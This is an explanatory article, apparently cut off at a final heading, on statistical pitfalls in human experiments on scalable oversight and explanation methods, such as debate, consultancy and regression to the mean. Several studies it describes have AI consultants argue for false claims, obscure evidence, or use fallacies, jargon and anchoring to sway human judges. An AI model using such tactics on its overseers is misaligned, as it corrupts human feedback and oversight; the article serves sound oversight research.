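# Statistical pitfalls in human experiments on AI oversight and explanation methods

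## What the experiments measure and how they are designed

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on questions they cannot easily answer themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind of answers they rated highly. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the answer is a claim from a science that the rater never studied, training rewards whatever looks right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes scalable oversight as the search for training methods that use AI's growing abilities to help people give accurate feedback to systems that surpass them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a wider definition, which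 also covers cases where human supervision is merely scarce.

Most of the methods give a person some form of AI help, and the obvious test is whether people judge more accurately with the help than without it. AI models often stand in for the people because they are cheap, and Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges. But people make errors of their own. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, single out automation bias, the habit of assuming that a machine's answer is right, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Results from AI judges may also not carry over to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read an AI debate. Among the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy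 fell from 85% to 79%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. The comparison is loose, because the people started much lower and had more room to improve, but it gives little support to the idea that AI judges can replace human ones in these tests.

### The protocols

In these experiments, the judge is the person who decides which answer or claim is correct, and the protocol is the procedure for helping the judge. Researchers pick questions whose answers they already know, so they can mark each judge's decision right or wrong. A judge's accuracy or confidence before the help is the baseline score. The same measure after the help is the final score, and the change score is the final score minus the baseline.

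In debate, two AI systems (or two people) argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in the hope that a lie is harder to keep up than to expose. In one of Carro and colleagues' tasks, the judge decides whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. The judge picks a statement, gives a confidence from 0 to 100, reads three short turns from each debater, and answers again.

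In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared consultancy with debate, using claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. An AI consultant argued that the claim was true or that it was false over three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline to compare debate with.

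Open consultancy removes that handicap because the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always trusts the adviser does as well as the adviser. Roger, who coined the term in 2024, meant an adviser trained to be convincing, but Kenton and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues use the term without requiring that training. In Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, judges questioned a chatbot about problems in law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. A typical task was to decide which of two answers about a Lojban sentence was right. The chatbot's answer was correct on three of each judge's four questions, so a judge who always trusted it would have scored 75%.

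In AI-assisted checking, a judge decides whether an existing answer is correct, and an AI does some of the work. In Recchia and colleagues' Study 2, people read long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and could search the web to verify them; one group also received research guidance from GPT-4. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar task in which raters decide whether a statement is accurate while looking at part of an AI's work on it, such as its searches, evidence or reasoning. The researchers tried eight such selections. They also tried showing raters two complete lines of reasoning, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This amounts to a one-turn debate, so there is no sharp boundary between checking and debate.

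Explanation studies come from explainable AI, a neighbouring field that develops ways to show people how a model reached its output. A doctor might see a scan, the model's diagnosis and a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced it, and then decide whether to accept the diagnosis. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, by McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), eighteen people lived for seven weeks with a radiator valve that learned their preferences, and they could consult charts of what it had learned. During that time, the researchers fed the system false data, and they then examined whether the charts had helped anyone notice and diagnose the problem. Many explanation studies only ask people how much they understand, trust or like the explanation, without scoring any decisions, and high ratings do not necessarily go with better judgement.

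### Four designs

Nearly all the experiments that do score decisions follow one of four plans, or a mixture of them.

| Design | What happens | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One group, measured before and after | Every judge answers, gets the help, and answers again | The average change score, which mixes the effect of the protocol with anything else that alters a second answer |
| Two groups, measured before and after | Researchers assign judges at random to two protocols, or to help and no help; everyone answers twice | The effect of one protocol compared with the other, with baseline scores to make the estimate more precise |
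| Two groups, measured only at the end | Researchers assign judges at random; everyone answers once, after the help | The same effect, usually with less precision |
| Each judge uses both protocols in turn | Half the judges start with each protocol, on different questions | The difference between protocols within the same person, provided that using one protocol does not change how people answer under the other |

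Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the protocol, including qualities that nobody measured. What the comparison group receives also matters greatly, and the next section covers it.

In Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, 192 people answered alone and then again after talking to the chatbot. A randomly assigned half first read arguments for both answers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured only at the end. Each of their 369 participants read one debate about a detective story and then named the culprit. People who have committed themselves to a first answer may defend it, and Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by not asking for one. Rahman and colleagues' experiment combines two of the designs. Their judges answered before and after every session, and averaged 6.6 consultancy sessions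 and 8.8 debates. With 448 sessions of each kind, about 68 people took part in consultancy and about 51 in debate. The study had 68 judges in total, so most of them must have used both protocols.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) counted the designs used in 274 trials of AI-assisted decisions, more than half of them medical, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In 124 trials, researchers randomised each person to work either with or without the AI throughout. In 65, each person did both, in a random order. In 46, each person made assisted and unassisted decisions that were shuffled together. In 21, researchers randomised nothing, and each person answered first without the AI and then again with it. This last design is probably more common than the count suggests, because the search was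 for papers that reported randomised trials.

Where the same person works both with and without help, the proviso in the table's last row needs attention. Wang and Baiocchi write the effect of constant AI help on the *t*-th decision as

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

where δₜ is the immediate effect of getting help for the first time at decision *t*, and Δₜ is the habituation effect, the further difference that comes from having had help on all the earlier decisions as well. They define a separate "skilling" effect for a person who has had help and then loses it, compared with someone who never had any. If people grow lazy with an AI, or learn when to distrust it, their unassisted answers later in the experiment no longer show how they would have done without it. Wang and Baiocchi demonstrate that the shuffled plan then gives biased estimates of τₜ. Only 51 of the 274 trials took any steps to measure changes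 of this kind.

### Fifty judges and one question

Suppose that 50 judges each read a debate and then answer one yes/no question, and that 30 of them answer correctly. Their accuracy is 60%. Another 50 judges from the same population would probably give a slightly different figure, and the standard error describes the typical size of such chance variation. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent judges it is

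SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of judges, so halving it takes four times as many people.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 46% to 74%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval here includes 50%, the accuracy expected from a judge who guesses.

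The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. If all 50 judges had tossed coins, at least 30 or at most 20 of them would be correct about 20% of the time, so the observed result of 30 correct has *p* = 0.20. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.20 does not mean that debate has a 20% chance of being useless, nor does it establish that debate has no effect.

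Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If debate brings judges to 60% accuracy, an experiment with 50 judges has only about a 24% chance of getting the 33 or more correct answers needed for statistical significance, so roughly three out of four such experiments would miss the effect. If debate brought judges to 70%, the power would be about 78%, close to the 80% that researchers usually aim for.

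The uncertainty is larger when the experiment has a comparison group. Suppose 25 of the 50 judges read a debate and 25 do not, and 15 of the first group (60%) and 12 of the second (48%) are right. The estimated benefit is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors, or 14 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −15 to +39 points, which is compatible with both a harmful protocol and a very helpful one. These figures assume one answer per judge. A later section covers how many judges and questions a study needs.

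Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of their detective debates with devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies, and found that judges shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). One of the devices was anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely on what they hear first. Its estimated effect was slightly larger, at 9.2 points, but far fewer judges had seen it, so the interval was wider (−2.4 to 20.4, *p* = 0.105). The lack of statistical significance does not show that anchoring was ineffective.

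A power calculation also applies only to the test it was made for. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 people would give 85% power to detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) when comparing the accuracy of assisted judges with that of the chatbot alone. That figure does not apply to their comparison between the two groups of judges.

### How rare and how small the studies are

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in the Scopus database and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of human testing. Only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people, and 13 of those did not report how many people took part.

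The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". An earlier survey with a different search had already found 220 user studies by mid-2022. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. A survey by Nauta and colleagues, summarised by McAreavey and colleagues, found tests on people in 22% of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020. The share depends heavily on which papers count as being about explanation, but in both surveys a large majority had no test on people.

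The 220 studies come from *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023), a survey covering January 2012 to July 2022. Of these studies, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size, even though the survey accepted a shortage of money or participants as a reason. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, which calculates in advance the sample size needed to detect an effect of a given size. A missing justification does not prove that a sample was too small, but the 26 studies that offered one tended to have larger samples. Of the 220 papers, 150 drew conclusions about users or people in general, including 127 that did so without justifying their sample size.

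Healthcare studies often have tiny samples. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, with an average of 34.5 users each. That average includes interview studies, which can reasonably be small, and a few large studies that raise it. Among the quantitative studies, 51% had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 participants each answered one question and accuracy was 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 84%. Clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often give each of them many cases, but this helps less than getting the same number of answers from different clinicians.

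Trials of AI-assisted decisions in general are larger. Wang and Baiocchi report a median of 89 decision-makers with 28 decisions each. The recent oversight experiments include both more and fewer people than that. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions, one per person, across five experiments, while all 896 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions came from 68 people.

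## Why a gain from before to after is not the effect of the method

Suppose judges answer a question, read a debate and answer again, and their accuracy rises from 50% to 62%. The debate may have caused all of the gain, part of it or none. More judges would make the estimate of the gain more precise, but would not show how much of it the debate caused.

Several other things raise a second score. Judges have had practice with the interface and the kind of question the researchers ask. They have also had more time, and may notice a detail they missed just by rereading the question. If the second round uses new questions, these may be easier. Almost any relevant text helps a person who knows nothing about the subject, so an encyclopedia article might have helped as much as the debate. If the researchers look only at judges who did badly at first, regression to the mean, which a later section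 explains, adds a further gain.

Let τ be the effect of the protocol and *g* the combined effect of everything else that alters a second score. The average change score of the judges who use the protocol is then

*D*₁ = τ + *g*

and a study with one group can estimate only the sum. A comparison group that goes through the same steps without the protocol has an average change score of *D*₀ = *g*, so *D*₁ − *D*₀ = τ. If judges who merely reconsider their answers rise from 50% to 58%, the debate in the example was worth 4 points, not 12.

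Random assignment makes *g* equal on average in the two groups, but only if both groups answer the same questions and have the same amount of time. If one group reads for ten minutes while the other answers again immediately, τ includes the effect of the extra thinking time.

### What the comparison group receives

The subtraction leaves the difference between two treatments, so the meaning of τ depends on what the comparison group gets. A comparison with judges who get no help measures the total effect of the help, including the effect of any facts that a single adviser would also have supplied. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore uses two baselines: a judge without advisers, and "double consultancy", in which two AI advisers write their arguments independently and the judge reads both. The judge hears from two advisers in both debate and double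 consultancy, so any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the advisers' responses to each other.

In Recchia and colleagues' Study 2, judges who read GPT-4's answer and then searched the web got 74% of the questions right, and those who also received its research guidance got 73%. Ten other people, who had only the web, also got 73%. The researchers did not assign these ten at random. Their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the true average for such people could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%. Still, the result gives no reason to credit the AI with the accuracy that the other judges reached after 20 minutes of research.

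Debate is commonly compared with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three sets of experiments in which judges were more accurate under debate. In the consultancies with human judges, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage could therefore come from the help of a second debater, the harm done by a consultant who must defend a falsehood, or both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends open consultancy as the cleaner comparison because it doesn't force the consultant to defend a falsehood.

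Open consultancy is harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had outperformed it with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser.

Comparing the judges' final accuracy with the AI's own shows whether the judges add anything. If the judges score lower, anyone who only wants correct answers should use the AI's answers instead. But oversight is also meant to catch the AI when it is wrong, and a protocol that does this well could be worth having even if it somewhat lowers overall accuracy. Researchers who make that argument need to report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got wrong.

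### Four grandmasters and no comparison group

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people chess ideas learned by AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that influence its plans, which they call concepts. They kept the concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

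For each concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's choice of move depends on it. In one of these, most players would take on h5 with a rook to press an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

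| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

The paper reports a gain of only 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than 15.

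All four players improved. If each were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, this would happen with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so a sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625. A two-sided test also counts four declines as equally extreme, which doubles the p-value to 0.125. Even when everyone improves, a sign test on four people cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05.

The sign test ignores the size of the gains, and that size is some evidence in the study's favour. Comparing 13 out of 52 with 24 out of 51, as if all the answers were independent, gives *p* ≈ 0.02. Schut and colleagues instead analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero.

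That standard error is too small. It would be about 0.32 even if the changes were as similar to one another as these counts allow, which would put the gain 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement was probably more than luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper suggests.

The players may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so the second set was not systematically easier, but the design does not control for practice. Schut and colleagues concede that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. They reply that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. This is plausible, but a grandmaster who solves none of 12 puzzles and then sees all 12 solutions has good reason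 to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle. The test scores may also have missed some learning. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another.

Schut and colleagues ran the missing comparison only on an AI student. They reasoned that any lessons from a stronger player might help, so they trained one copy of the student on puzzles for a concept and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy trained on random positions also improved on the concept's puzzles, though significantly less. No grandmaster studied random positions, so nobody knows how much of the grandmasters' 22-point gain studying them would have produced.

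The researchers could have added a comparison without recruiting a fifth world champion, by testing each player on four concepts but showing the solutions for only two of them, chosen at random. Improvement on the other two would have estimated how much practice and priming contributed, though it might have been an overestimate if lessons on one concept help with another. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one, but a larger study with the same design would still not identify what caused the improvement.

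### A gain that copying would have exceeded

The judges in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1 also improved, from 55% accuracy when they answered alone to 71% after they had questioned the chatbot. The paper's statistical model predicts a rise from 56.2% to 69.0% (*p* < 0.001). Those two figures appear to describe only the half of the judges who did not read prepared arguments for both answers, since that group's final accuracy was 69%.

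The judges scored 71% (95% interval 68% to 74%), significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the answers the chatbot had given the researchers beforehand. Without that comparison, the result would look like a success for human oversight.

Much of the gain came from judges deferring to the chatbot. The probability they gave to its original answer rose from 53% to 81%. On average, the odds they gave that answer grew by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, and still by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Each judge had one question where the original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 judges (38%) got that question right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In about 40 others, judges drew contradictory statements out of the chatbot or pieced the answer together from several replies, which is closer to what oversight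 requires.

Final accuracy was 73% with the prepared arguments, the protocol under test, and 69% without them. The published intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +10 points for this 4-point difference, so the experiment found no clear overall benefit but does not rule out a useful one.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rose more in the group that read the arguments, and report a coefficient of −0.12 (*p* = 0.43). This coefficient appears to be the gap between the groups before any help. That reading would put the starting accuracy of the group with arguments at about 53%, which fits the overall starting accuracy of 55%. If so, accuracy rose by about 20 points with the arguments and 13 without, and the published p-value does not test the difference between these gains.

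The experiment's other results were mixed. In an unplanned exploratory analysis, judges who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot got wrong (*p* < 0.001). But they had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), which measures the squared distance between a judge's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Judges without the arguments trusted the chatbot more, and the chatbot was usually right.

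### Comparing two verdicts of significance

Even when a study has a proper comparison group, researchers sometimes fail to compare the groups directly. They test each group's final score against its own baseline, find a significant gain in one group but not in the other, and conclude that the first protocol is better.

Suppose that judges gain 12 percentage points with debate and 8 points with consultancy, each with a standard error of 5 points. The gain with debate is 2.4 standard errors above zero (*p* = 0.016), and the gain with consultancy is 1.6 (*p* = 0.11). It is tempting to report that debate works and consultancy does not. The correct test divides the difference between the two gains by its own standard error:

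*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = (12 − 8)/√(5² + 5²) ≈ 0.57

This gives *p* = 0.57, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to +18 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either protocol. With standard errors of this size, the gains would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant.

The formula assumes that different judges use the two protocols. If the same judges use both, researchers should calculate the difference between the protocols for each judge and test whether the average difference is zero.

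Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, stress that the problem goes beyond the arbitrary threshold of 0.05. Moving the threshold does not help, because neither p-value measures the difference between the groups.

This mistake would be easy to make with the results of Recchia and colleagues' Study 1. Judges were 73% accurate with the prepared arguments and 69% accurate without them, a difference with a p-value of about 0.17, and Recchia and colleagues do not claim an overall advantage. But judges without the arguments were significantly less accurate than the chatbot (75%, *p* = 0.003), while judges with them were not (*p* = 0.37), so a careless reader could conclude that the arguments brought people up to the AI's level.

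Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, calculated how often this method finds a difference where none exists. Suppose that two protocols are equally good, and that each group's own before-and-after test has a probability *P* of being significant. Exactly one of the two tests will then be significant with probability

2*P*(1 − *P*)

If nothing raises the second score, *P* is 0.05 and the method produces a false difference 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%. The rate peaks at 50% when *P* = 0.5. With three groups, the probability that the verdicts disagree is 3*P*(1 − *P*), which can reach 75%.

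Bland and Altman checked the formula with 10,000 simulated trials of 30 people per group, in which both groups improved by the same amount and *P* was about 0.75. Exactly one group improved significantly in 37.1% of the trials. A direct comparison of final scores, adjusted for the baseline, was significant in 4.6%, close to the 5% expected when the groups do not differ.

Before-and-after experiments on oversight are especially prone to this error. Practice and new information raise most second scores, so *P* is well above 0.05, while small samples keep it well below 1. If both protocols in the invented example truly added 10 points, *P* and the chance of contradictory verdicts would both be about one half. In half of those cases, the protocol with the significant gain would be the one the researchers hoped to promote.

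The mistake is common in medicine. Bland and Altman describe a trial of an "anti-ageing" face cream in which wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (*p* = 0.013) but not with the same cream minus its active ingredient (*p* = 0.11). The press reported that the cream worked, although the difference between the groups was not significant. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes a trial that compared a computer presentation with a printed handout. The trial's abstract claimed a benefit for the computer based on a test within one group, while the main text reported no significant difference between the groups. In research on debate, Carro and colleagues report a significant gain for debate (*p* = 0.028) alongside a non-significant change for consultancy (*p* = 1.0), and a later section compares the two directly.

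The error can also hide a real difference. If both groups improve significantly, one may still have improved much more than the other, and only a test that directly compares their gains would detect it.

Readers make a similar mistake when they compare two groups by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. With equal standard errors, two separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, whereas the direct test needs only 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.77. As an article in The Psychologist explains, the two intervals together are about 40% wider than the interval for the difference, so the overlap rule misses real effects. In the debate example, the separate intervals are 2 to 22 points and −2 to 18 points, but the relevant interval is the one for the difference, −10 to +18 points.

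## Judges grouped by their first answer: regression to the mean

Accuracy can stay at 60% because nobody changed their answer, or because the protocol corrected some judges and misled as many others. To find out which, researchers divide the judges by their first answer and count, for example, how many of those who started out wrong ended up right. These counts are easy to misread, because some of those judges would have got the answer right at a second attempt without any help.

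### Why extreme scores move back

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people with an extreme first score to score closer to average the second time. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who on average get less extreme marks in the final without having become less able. Their midterm marks came partly from ability and partly from luck, and the luck does not carry over to the final.

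Suppose that a judge's baseline score *X* and final score *Y* share a lasting component *T*, the judge's ability, and that each score also has its own chance component:

*X* = *T* + *e*₁ and *Y* = *T* + *e*₂

The chance components average zero, have the same variance, and are unrelated to *T* and to each other. Nothing happens to the judges between the two measurements. The best straight line for predicting *Y* from *X* then has the slope

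Cov(*X*, *Y*)/Var(*X*) = Var(*T*)/(Var(*T*) + Var(*e*)) = ρ

where ρ is the pre-post correlation. Both scores have the same mean μ, so

expected final score = μ + ρ × (baseline score − μ)

On average, judges keep only a fraction ρ of their distance from the mean.

Suppose judges answer 20 questions, and later 20 new ones, with an average accuracy of 60%. Their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Luck on 20 questions adds about as much variation, so the correlation ρ between the two scores is about 0.5. Judges who scored 40% the first time will average 60 + 0.5 × (40 − 60) = 50% the second time, a gain of 10 points without any help. Judges who scored 80% will fall to an average of 70%.

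Shorter tests make this worse. With four questions per test, ρ drops to about 0.17, and judges who got one question right (25%) on the first test will average about 54% on the second. A researcher who showed these judges a debate between the tests could report that it had more than doubled their accuracy.

The pattern also appears in reverse. Judges who scored 80% on the second test averaged only 70% on the first. The protocol could not have affected their first scores, which they obtained before using it.

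If the two scores have different standard deviations, the slope becomes ρ × SD(*Y*)/SD(*X*). *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* applies this to the heights of parents and their children, the case in which Francis Galton first described regression in the nineteenth century. Both generations average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and the correlation is 0.5, so the slope is 0.7. A parent of 70.2 inches is one standard deviation above the mean, but the child's expected height is 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above the mean.

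*Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to the essay with the exam example, rightly objects that "regression" describes a change without explaining it. In oversight experiments, the change might come from guessing, misread questions or lapses of attention, all of which researchers can try to reduce. The reply also points out that the expected change depends on the group a person is compared with. If a judge who scored 40% comes from a pool of novices who average 45%, the same formula with ρ = 0.5 predicts 42.5% the next time, not 50%.

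### Why the weakest judges seem to gain the most

Subtracting the baseline score from both sides of the formula gives the expected change score:

expected change = −(1 − ρ) × (baseline score − μ)

Judges who start below the mean tend to gain and those who start above it tend to lose, even if the protocol does nothing. Across all judges, the correlation between baseline and change is −√((1 − ρ)/2), or −0.5 when ρ = 0.5. So if the weakest judges gained the most, that is not evidence that the protocol especially helps weak judges.

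Floor and ceiling effects add to the pattern. A judge who already gives the right answer a probability of 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one who gives it 20% can gain up to 80. If the questions are easy, the best judges have almost no room to improve, however useful the protocol is.

When each judge answers a single yes/no question, every score is either the lowest or the highest possible. Suppose that 100 judges guess at random, read a debate that has no effect on them, and guess again. About 50 are wrong at first, and about 25 of them are right the second time, while about 25 of the judges who were right at first become wrong. Accuracy is about 50% both times, yet the debate seems to have corrected half of the judges who were wrong at first.

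Most real judges know something and tend to repeat themselves. Suppose that 60% are right at first. Half of all the judges then keep their answer, and the other half answer afresh with the same 60% chance of being right. This makes ρ equal to 0.5, and the formula works with a baseline score of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one:

- Wrong at first: 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.30, so 30% end up right.
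- Right at first: 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.80, so 20% end up wrong.

Among 100 judges, 12 of the 40 who were wrong at first and 12 of the 60 who were right switch answers, so accuracy stays at 60%. The protocol still seems to correct people more often than it misleads them, because 30% of the wrong judges switch and only 20% of the right ones do. Whenever judges switch answers but accuracy stays the same and above 50%, the correction rate will be higher than the misleading rate, because fewer judges start out wrong.

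### Who changed their minds about COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues provide enough detail to examine these rates in a real experiment. They surveyed 650 people and chose 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of sessions behind them:

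| | Debate (448 sessions) | Consultancy (448 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) |
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 43 of 283 (15.2%) | 85 of 275 (30.9%) |

Accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by about 1.3 points with consultancy. A figure caption in the paper gives *p* < 0.01 for the fall, which cannot be right if the p-value refers to the change itself. In consultancy, 85 answers changed from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 70% of the time.

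The bottom two rows show that debate's advantage in this experiment came from judges who started out right. They were only half as likely to end up wrong after a debate as after a consultancy, while those who started out wrong were about equally likely to end up right under either protocol.

This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that debate helps sceptical judges "who initially misjudge claims" move towards accurate views, with a gain of 4.7 points. That figure is the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy among all sceptics, including those who were right from the start. Among the sceptics who were wrong at first, 38 of 82 (46%) were right after a debate and 44 of 90 (49%) after a consultancy.

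The results support dividing judges by their first answer, despite the risk of misinterpretation. Judges switched answers in 164 of the 448 consultancy sessions, which the average change of −1.3 points does not show. If their answers were used to train an AI, each judge who abandoned a correct answer would cause the training to reward a false one. How often a protocol misleads people matters most when choosing one for questions they usually get right, while the correction rate matters more for questions they usually get wrong.

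### When the consultant agreed with the judge

The consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, which in 225 sessions was the one the judge had already chosen. That answer was wrong in 90 of these sessions, and the judge still ended up right in 17 of them (18.9%) after hearing three rounds of argument for it. The answer was right in the other 135 sessions, but the judge ended up wrong in 14 of them (10.4%).

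The 31 switches split almost evenly between corrections and new errors, so they don't show that agreement from the consultant corrects people more than it misleads them. The two rates differ mainly because fewer judges were wrong to begin with. A simple model fits both rates fairly well. If 70% of judges kept their first answer and 30% answered afresh with 60% accuracy, 18% of the judges who were wrong at first would end up right, and 12% of those who were right at first would end up wrong.

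This suggests that many answers were unstable, but does not show how often judges would have switched without a consultant. A consultant's support probably makes people keep their answer, in which case unaided judges would switch more often. But a weak argument for their own view, or a consultant they distrust, can also make people doubt that view. Sceptics abandoned a wrong answer that the consultant supported in 13 of 47 sessions, and mainstream judges did so in only 4 of 43. These small numbers are weak evidence that some of the switching was a reaction to the consultant. Measuring the natural switching rate would have required judges who answered twice without a consultant, and the experiment had none.

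A comparison with the sessions in which the consultant disagreed is more informative. When a correct consultant opposed a mistaken judge, the judge ended up right in 62 of 83 sessions (74.7%), compared with 18.9% when the consultant supported the error, a difference of 56 percentage points. When an incorrect consultant opposed a judge who was right, the judge ended up wrong in 71 of 140 sessions (50.7%), compared with 10.4% when the consultant agreed with the judge, a difference of 40 points. Chance determined which side the consultant took, so judges with unstable answers should be about equally common in both groups of each comparison. Regression to the mean therefore cannot account for the differences, which indicate that the consultants changed many judges' answers.

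They may also have been more persuasive when they were right. Treating the sessions as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 31 points for the gap between 56 and 40 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each judge took part in several sessions.

### The same judges in a fixed order

Comparing debate with consultancy is less reliable because judges were not randomly assigned to the protocols. According to the paper's appendix, all 68 judges did consultancy first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The consultancy results therefore include 17 judges who were not chosen for the debates, and everyone who judged a debate had already practised on several consultancies.

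The selection alone is unlikely to explain debate's 10-point advantage in final accuracy. The 17 judges were a quarter of the consultancy group. If all judges did similar numbers of sessions, the 17 would have had to score 40 points lower than the others to lower the group's average by 10 points. Accuracy before the help was also nearly the same in the two phases (61.4% and 63.2%), so the later judges were not much better unaided.

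The order of the protocols is harder to dismiss. By the time of the debates, the judges had spent an average of over an hour with an AI that argued for false claims about half the time. They may have learned not to give up a correct answer too easily, and the debates stood out because fewer judges gave one up. Restricting the comparison to the 51 people who used both protocols would remove the selection effect but not the order effect. The researchers could have addressed the order effect by starting half the judges on debate.

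The version of the paper that Rahman and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Its abstract gives debate's advantage as 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point figure matches the COVID-19 result, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably about 4 points.

### Did mainstream judges benefit more?

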